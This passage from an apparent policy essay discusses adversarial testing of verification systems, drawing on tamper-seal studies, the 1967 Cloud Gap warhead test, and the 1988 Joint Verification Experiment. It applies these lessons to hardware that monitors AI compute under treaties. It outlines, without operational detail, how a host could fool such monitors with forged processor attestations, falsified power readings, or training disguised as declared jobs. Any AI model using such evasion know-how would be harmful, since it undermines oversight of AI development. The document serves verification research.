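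AI developers can't copy the whole arrangement. A cipher's designers lose nothing by publishing it, whereas an AI company regards its model as a trade secret and might make attacks easier by describing its safeguards in full. Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a break, which is any attack that needs less work than the designers promised. But AI developers could invite outside attacks before anyone relies on a model. HAWK's designers did this, so they could withdraw HAWK in a day. A developer that waits until its model has millions of users has to weigh every adverse finding against the disruption of taking the model away from them.

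## Testing systems that check whether promises are kept

A company that hires a red team to attack its chatbot's safeguards wants them to work, even if it would rather not publish the result. But a country that lets foreign inspectors seal its uranium containers may want the seals to fail without anyone noticing. It also guards the building at night and can study the equipment for years. This makes the host, meaning the country or company under inspection, the most likely attacker, and the inspectors also need its permission to be there.

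This makes null findings harder to believe. In the earlier example of a red team that finds 70% of flaws, a clean report left a 23% chance of a flaw. But a team working for a country that might cheat may keep a flaw secret to use it later. If it hides half of the flaws it finds, its clean report leaves a 39% chance, and if it hides them all, the report is worthless. The inspecting country can mislead too, for instance by exaggerating a flaw to demand more access. Rivals will therefore distrust any test the other side ran alone.

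Warnings are also riskier under an arms agreement than in coordinated disclosure, because the governments that need the warning are the same ones that might exploit the flaw.

### The Los Alamos seal studies

Roger Johnston led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, that spent more than a decade attacking tamper-indicating seals. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, by Johnston and Garcia, describes tests of 94 designs, from adhesive tape to electronic devices. Most were in widespread use, some for critical purposes. A seal counted as defeated if its normal inspection would miss the attack.

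The team defeated all 94 seals, using 132 different attacks. An attack took 4.3 minutes on average, ranging from three seconds to about two hours, and the tools and supplies cost an average of $56. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones, since each extra dollar in price added less than a second to the time needed to defeat a seal.

*New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) reports that the team had studied 244 seals in detail, including some for nuclear uses, and had developed 393 successful attacks. The fastest attack on each seal took a median of 43 seconds, and the team typically needed 12 minutes to think of it. The earlier average covered every attack instead of only the fastest, so these shorter times don't mean that seals had got worse.

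Johnston also states how the team knew that its attacks worked, which is unusual and useful. The team had proved only 7% of them in rigorous blind tests with people who used or inspected the seals, and another 7% had passed a more informal test. For 52%, users accepted that the attack would work after a demonstration or briefing, and for 34% the team relied on its own judgement. The strongest evidence covers about 28 of the 393 attacks. The general conclusion probably survives, since seals would still be unreliable even if half the attacks failed in practice, but most of the attacks were never tested against an inspector who had a real chance to detect them.

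The team published totals and general lessons but not its methods. The paper on the 94 seals dates from 1996, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (1997) said in a press release that its researchers had defeated every seal they had studied. People with a legitimate interest in physical security could contact the team for more detail. *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) was an invited talk to the US-Russia working group on seals, given in Moscow in September 2006, so the laboratory was willing to discuss the subject with a country that might one day have reason to defeat an American seal.

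Ten years of publishing totals did not obviously lead to better seals on the market. In 2006 the team was still defeating every seal it studied. It did learn from its attacks that an ordinary seal has to preserve the evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide it. The team therefore built nearly two dozen prototypes of an "anti-evidence" seal, which stores a piece of information from the day it is installed and erases it if anyone tampers. Instead of hiding evidence, an attacker would have to restore the erased information.

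Johnston considers these seals much more secure, but the article gives no results of attacks on them. The testers had also become designers by then, so someone else should do the testing.

### Real and fake warheads

In 1965, the United States offered to transfer 60,000 kg of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union transferred 40,000 kg. Each country would destroy nuclear weapons to obtain the material. Inspectors would have to confirm that the weapons were real without learning how to build them, and nobody knew whether this was possible.

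The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* describes a programme that the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran jointly from 1963 to test whether arms control measures were technically feasible. The programme's largest exercise, Field Test 34 (FT-34), took place at four American weapons plants between June and October 1967.

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's final report, *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), describes a test in which the organisers mixed 40 real weapons due for retirement with 32 fakes. The 26 inspectors, all but one serving military officers, had experience in nuclear weapons, chemistry or both. They worked in teams of two or four and judged whether each weapon was real. Their access varied, and specialists counted the classified facts that each level of access exposed. After the test, evaluators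 scored how valuable the information about the weapons would be to a foreign country.

| What inspectors could do | Real weapons recognised | Fakes spotted | Classified items exposed | Value of the weapon information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure and weigh the outside | 85% | 3% | 34 | 9 |
| Also look through open access doors and use a Geiger counter | 90% | 40% | 41 | 18 |
| Also take photographs and finer radiation readings | 92% | 53% | 60 | 27 |
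| Also study X-ray images | 95% | 62% | 112 | 97 |

At the lowest level of access, inspectors were right about 49% of the time. They would have done better by calling every weapon real, since 40 of the 72 (56%) were real. At the highest level of access, X-rays raised the share of fakes spotted by only nine percentage points but more than tripled the value of the information that leaked.

Inspectors scored low on fakes partly because the rules required them to call a weapon real unless they could give a reason for doubt. The organisers had also designed one of the four types of fake to pass even the X-ray inspection. The 3% is therefore a poor guide to how often people notice a clumsy fake. But a country that wanted to cheat would also prepare its fakes carefully, so the test was reasonably realistic.

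Inspectors then helped to analyse the recovered uranium and plutonium in the plants' own laboratories, or watched technicians do it. Plant staff secretly interfered with 187 of the 504 steps, and inspectors caught seven of these, or 4%. They caught most of the seven because of faulty equipment or a mistake by the laboratory staff. Staff interfered with 12 steps for a final team of three professional scientists, who caught none.

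The agency concluded that a determined host could make the content of weapons-grade uranium look up to 5% higher than it was. A country that owed 40,000 kg could then have withheld about 1,900 kg. The agency therefore recommended that inspectors have complete control of the laboratory. It also found that inspectors would need complete access to the destruction process to be reasonably sure that the weapons were real.

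The agency estimated that a specially built plant would expose one classified item instead of 34 at the lowest level of access, but inspectors would still have very little reason to believe that the weapons were real.

Some officials thought the exercise had been unnecessary. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a staff memo written a month after the test, argued that it didn't matter whether the weapons were real, because the treaty proposal required only the agreed amounts of material. The staff had expected few surprises and saw no reason to change their minds. The argument about weapons is reasonable, but it makes the laboratory tests the most important part of the exercise, and the memo doesn't mention them.

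The final report of January 1969 was secret. In September 2005, Secrecy News' *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons (1967)* (2005) announced that the Federation of American Scientists had obtained the report and put it online. The article called the test "scarcely a footnote" in history. According to Aftergood (2014), the National Archives released three boxes of Cloud Gap reports nine years later.

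Much of the secrecy was justified, because the full report contains details of weapon designs. But the government could have published the number of fakes spotted and the 4% detection rate in the laboratories without revealing how anything worked. Physicists outside the government had to think about the problem without these figures. Even prompt publication might not have impressed Moscow, because Americans had played both the inspectors and the cheats.

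Researchers have since looked for ways to avoid the choice between certainty and secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* compares two newer designs with the conclusions of the 1969 report. The first, from 2014, compares how neutrons pass through and emerge from the submitted items without the inspector ever measuring anything secret. The second, from 2016, physically scrambles the measurement to confirm a match without revealing what is inside. The 2014 paper supported its design with calculations, and the 2016 paper claimed that its method should work in principle. Both designs would still need a test like FT-34, in which skilled people try to pass off a fake.

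### Two explosions in 1988

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. *Joint Verification Experiment*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how each side responded by inviting the other's scientists to its test site to measure a nuclear explosion with their own instruments. The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

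The United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept CORRTEX, a system that calculates the size of an explosion from the shock wave in the ground close to it. On the day of the second test, a US government statement said that the experiments had demonstrated the method's "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" (Reagan Library, 1988). The statement is weak evidence because the government already favored the method and issued its praise on the day of the test, but outsiders could check part of the result.

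Explosions send seismic waves around the world, which seismologists can record without anyone's permission. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated the yield of the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They also concluded that the comparison supported earlier findings on Soviet compliance with the treaty.

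The seismic estimate of 113 kilotons had an uncertainty factor of 1.28, so there was a 68% chance that the true yield lay between about 88 and 145 kilotons. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, that estimate alone leaves roughly a 13% chance that the explosion broke the limit. On-site measurements can reduce that doubt and help seismologists calibrate their method for other explosions.

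The treaty was ratified in 1990, and the center credits the experiment with making this possible. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist who took part, thought the experiment's most important result was the trust that developed between the two sides. Participants may overrate the importance of their own meeting, and relations had to improve before either country would admit the other's weapons scientists at all. But the openness also had a practical benefit, because both sides watched the same explosion at the same time and neither had to rely on a report the other had edited.

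The experiment was meant to show that the methods worked, and neither side had a red team trying to falsify the other's readings, so it was not an adversarial test. It is good evidence that the instruments were accurate and that a host could tolerate them, but it doesn't show how well they would have worked against a host that wanted to cheat. FT-34 had tested resistance to cheating, but without a rival present.

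### Lucid Computing's testbed

Verification of AI agreements is at a much earlier stage. In July 2026, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. An agreement to do this would need ways to check, for example, that a computing cluster is only running finished models and not training new ones.

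Lucid Computing, a startup that builds this kind of equipment, is setting up a site for attacking it. The first version has two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. The servers are in a government-funded research institute that runs clusters for domestic users, and they will do real work during the tests. The system is meant to check claims about where the computing takes place, what it is used for, and which model is loaded.

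The evidence for these claims comes from several sources:

1. A security board starts before the rest of the server, checks the built-in software, gives the server an identity and signs its power readings.
2. Protected areas inside the processors produce a signed statement of which software and model are running.
3. A special network card and a traffic limiter restrict and record how much data goes in and out, without keeping the contents.
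4. A separate computer in the cluster compares all this with a signed list of the jobs that the operator declared. It then issues a receipt linked to the previous one, which makes it hard to remove a receipt unnoticed.

If one layer of verification fails, another may still detect the cheating. For example, an operator who disguised the training of a secret model as a harmless job would have to falsify the power readings as well as the job list.

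Lucid builds and repairs the system, while the institute has authority over the red team and sets the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. The parties agree on a publication protocol before testing begins, and the results are published whether or not they are favorable. The main parts of the technology are now untested or not yet started, and Lucid hopes to have them red-teamed within 18 months. It plans to publish the red team's methods, the protocol as the parties used it, and an open design that others can copy.

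The institute is well placed to play the cheat because it runs the building and the computers, as a host would under a treaty. But it also agreed to take part in the project and may want it to succeed. Lucid's announcement lists the kinds of attack the red team will try, including forged statements from the processors, false power readings and physical tampering. Lucid therefore knows roughly what the test will involve, even if it never sees the plan.

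The acceptance targets are less demanding than the rest of the arrangement:

| Target | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10% on H100 benchmarks | How far an operator could falsify the readings |
| Detect unauthorised moves of the chips | How many moves the system may miss, and how many false alarms it may raise |
| Detect network traffic above the approved limits | The same, and how much can leak out below the limits |
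| Fix every serious security flaw found during the tests | How many flaws there may be before the system counts as a failure |

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a consistent error of 10% could hide the work of 10,000 chips. A system that the red team broke every day could still meet the target for repairs if Lucid fixed each flaw. That target makes sense for a builder that wants to improve its product, but a buyer would want to know how often the attacks worked before the repairs. Lucid doesn't say in its account who chose the targets.

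Lucid acknowledges other limits. Sixteen chips are far fewer than a leading AI company uses, nobody has solved how to scale to 100,000, and the equipment can't detect an undeclared cluster. Lucid says the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

All of this is the builder's own description. Lucid hasn't named the institute, and in early December 2026 neither the text of the protocol nor any test results appeared to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institute depends on Lucid for money, what Lucid may remove from a report, how long it may delay one, or when the first result is due. The commitment to publish negative findings is one of the clearest in the field, but it would be much more convincing if Lucid published the protocol and a release date now, before it knows how the tests will go.

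### How little anyone has attacked

Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, publishes an assessment of progress in AI verification. According to Lucid Computing's summary, adversarial validation is among the least developed parts of the field. Amodo grades the security of the necessary servers, the installation of network monitors and physical security as not on track. Red-teaming has not started for recomputation, in which a checker repeats some of the declared work on a trusted machine and compares the results.

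Amodo is not a neutral judge, because it would benefit if more money went into the field. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* presents the firm's work alongside Lucid's and describes Lucid's testbed as already operating, though Lucid's own account doesn't clearly establish this. But Amodo is building a recomputation system itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate how untested the approach is.

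MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that still needs red-teaming "on the drawing board" before anyone attacks it in a laboratory. *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, the call for a 2026 research meeting, includes as one of its research questions how to evaluate verification against deliberate evasion.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the summary of that meeting, notes that the protected areas inside processors give only limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters for Lucid's third claim, about which model is loaded, because a host has physical access to the processors. The other layers may compensate for this weakness, but to find out, someone has to try to get past all the layers at once.

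### A flaw that nobody can remove for a year

Suppose two rival countries agree to limit the training of AI models and install 5,000 monitoring devices in each other's data centres. Four months later, a red team discovers that a host can train a model while the device reports that the cluster is only running finished models. Replacing the devices will take a year. This is a hard case for all three rules, because publishing the finding might help someone cheat, but keeping it secret would leave both countries relying on faulty devices.

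Independent control of the test plan becomes more important here, but it requires a joint red team rather than an outside firm, because neither country would trust a plan that the other had written. Both countries should have experts on the team, as both had scientists at the two explosions in 1988, and the team should attack devices that it draws at random from the common stock. Each country can still test the devices in secret at home, so a host may have known since the second month about a flaw that the joint team finds in the fourth.

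The countries also need to agree on publication terms before they install anything. Once the flaw is known, a government with a secret training run will want to delay publication, while one that regrets signing the agreement will want to publicize it widely. The terms could require the red team to inform both governments at the same hour, and could state that finding a flaw isn't a breach of the agreement but automatically leads to extra inspections. Inspectors would also have to re-examine the records from the first four months, since the flaw already existed then.

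The rule of publishing findings, whatever they are, is the hardest to apply because it matters who learns the attack method. Johnston's *A Model for How to Disclose Physical Security Vulnerabilities* offers a scoring system for disclosure decisions. It starts from the problem that disclosing a flaw can help attackers, but the people who could fix it are unlikely to do so if they haven't heard of it.

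The decision to share a method depends on how likely a host is to exploit the flaw and how likely inspectors are to catch it. As an invented example, suppose the chance of exploitation is 5% if the red team keeps the method secret and 20% if the team shares it with both governments. Inspectors visit every month and, without knowing the method, have a 10% chance of detecting the cheating on each visit. Cheating would then have a 28% chance of going undetected for a year. If the team keeps the method secret, the overall chance of a year of undetected cheating is 5% × 28%, or 1.4%.

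If knowing the method raises the inspectors' chance of catching a cheat to 30% per visit, a cheat has a 1.4% chance of going undetected for the year. The overall chance of undetected cheating then falls to about 0.3%, even though cheating has become four times as likely. If the knowledge doesn't help the inspectors, the overall chance rises to 5.6%. Sharing the method is therefore a good idea when inspectors can use it.

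The seal studies suggest that defenders can often counter an attack without waiting for new devices. Johnston found that 60% of the attacks had simple and cheap countermeasures, which more often changed how people installed and inspected the seal than the seal itself. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. Johnston and Garcia also thought that detection would improve dramatically for many seals if security staff knew which attacks to look for. Nobody knows whether AI monitoring devices would be as easy to protect, but defenders may still have some protection during a year without new devices.

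The case for secrecy is stronger when the host is a company rather than a government, because the inspectors can learn the method without the company learning it. Two rival governments can't arrange this, since each is both inspector and host.

The public should hear within days that the devices have a flaw, which claim it affects, what other evidence still supports that claim, and when the replacements will arrive. The method can stay secret until then, but the agreement should set a latest date for publishing it, such as 15 months after the discovery, so that a slow replacement programme can't delay publication indefinitely. The early notice is needed even though opponents will use it against the agreement, because other countries may have installed the same equipment, and legislators who voted for the agreement need to know that one of its checks no longer works.

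If no countermeasure exists and no other evidence supports the claim, the governments should say that they won't be able to verify the claim for a year. They could agree to switch off some of the clusters or admit more inspectors until the replacements arrive. Both would be expensive, which is a good reason to attack the devices before installing them. The final report on FT-34 recommended another thorough test before any agreement on foreign inspections, because the first test had shown "that all problems cannot be anticipated". It recommended running the new test in the actual facilities with the actual types of weapon.
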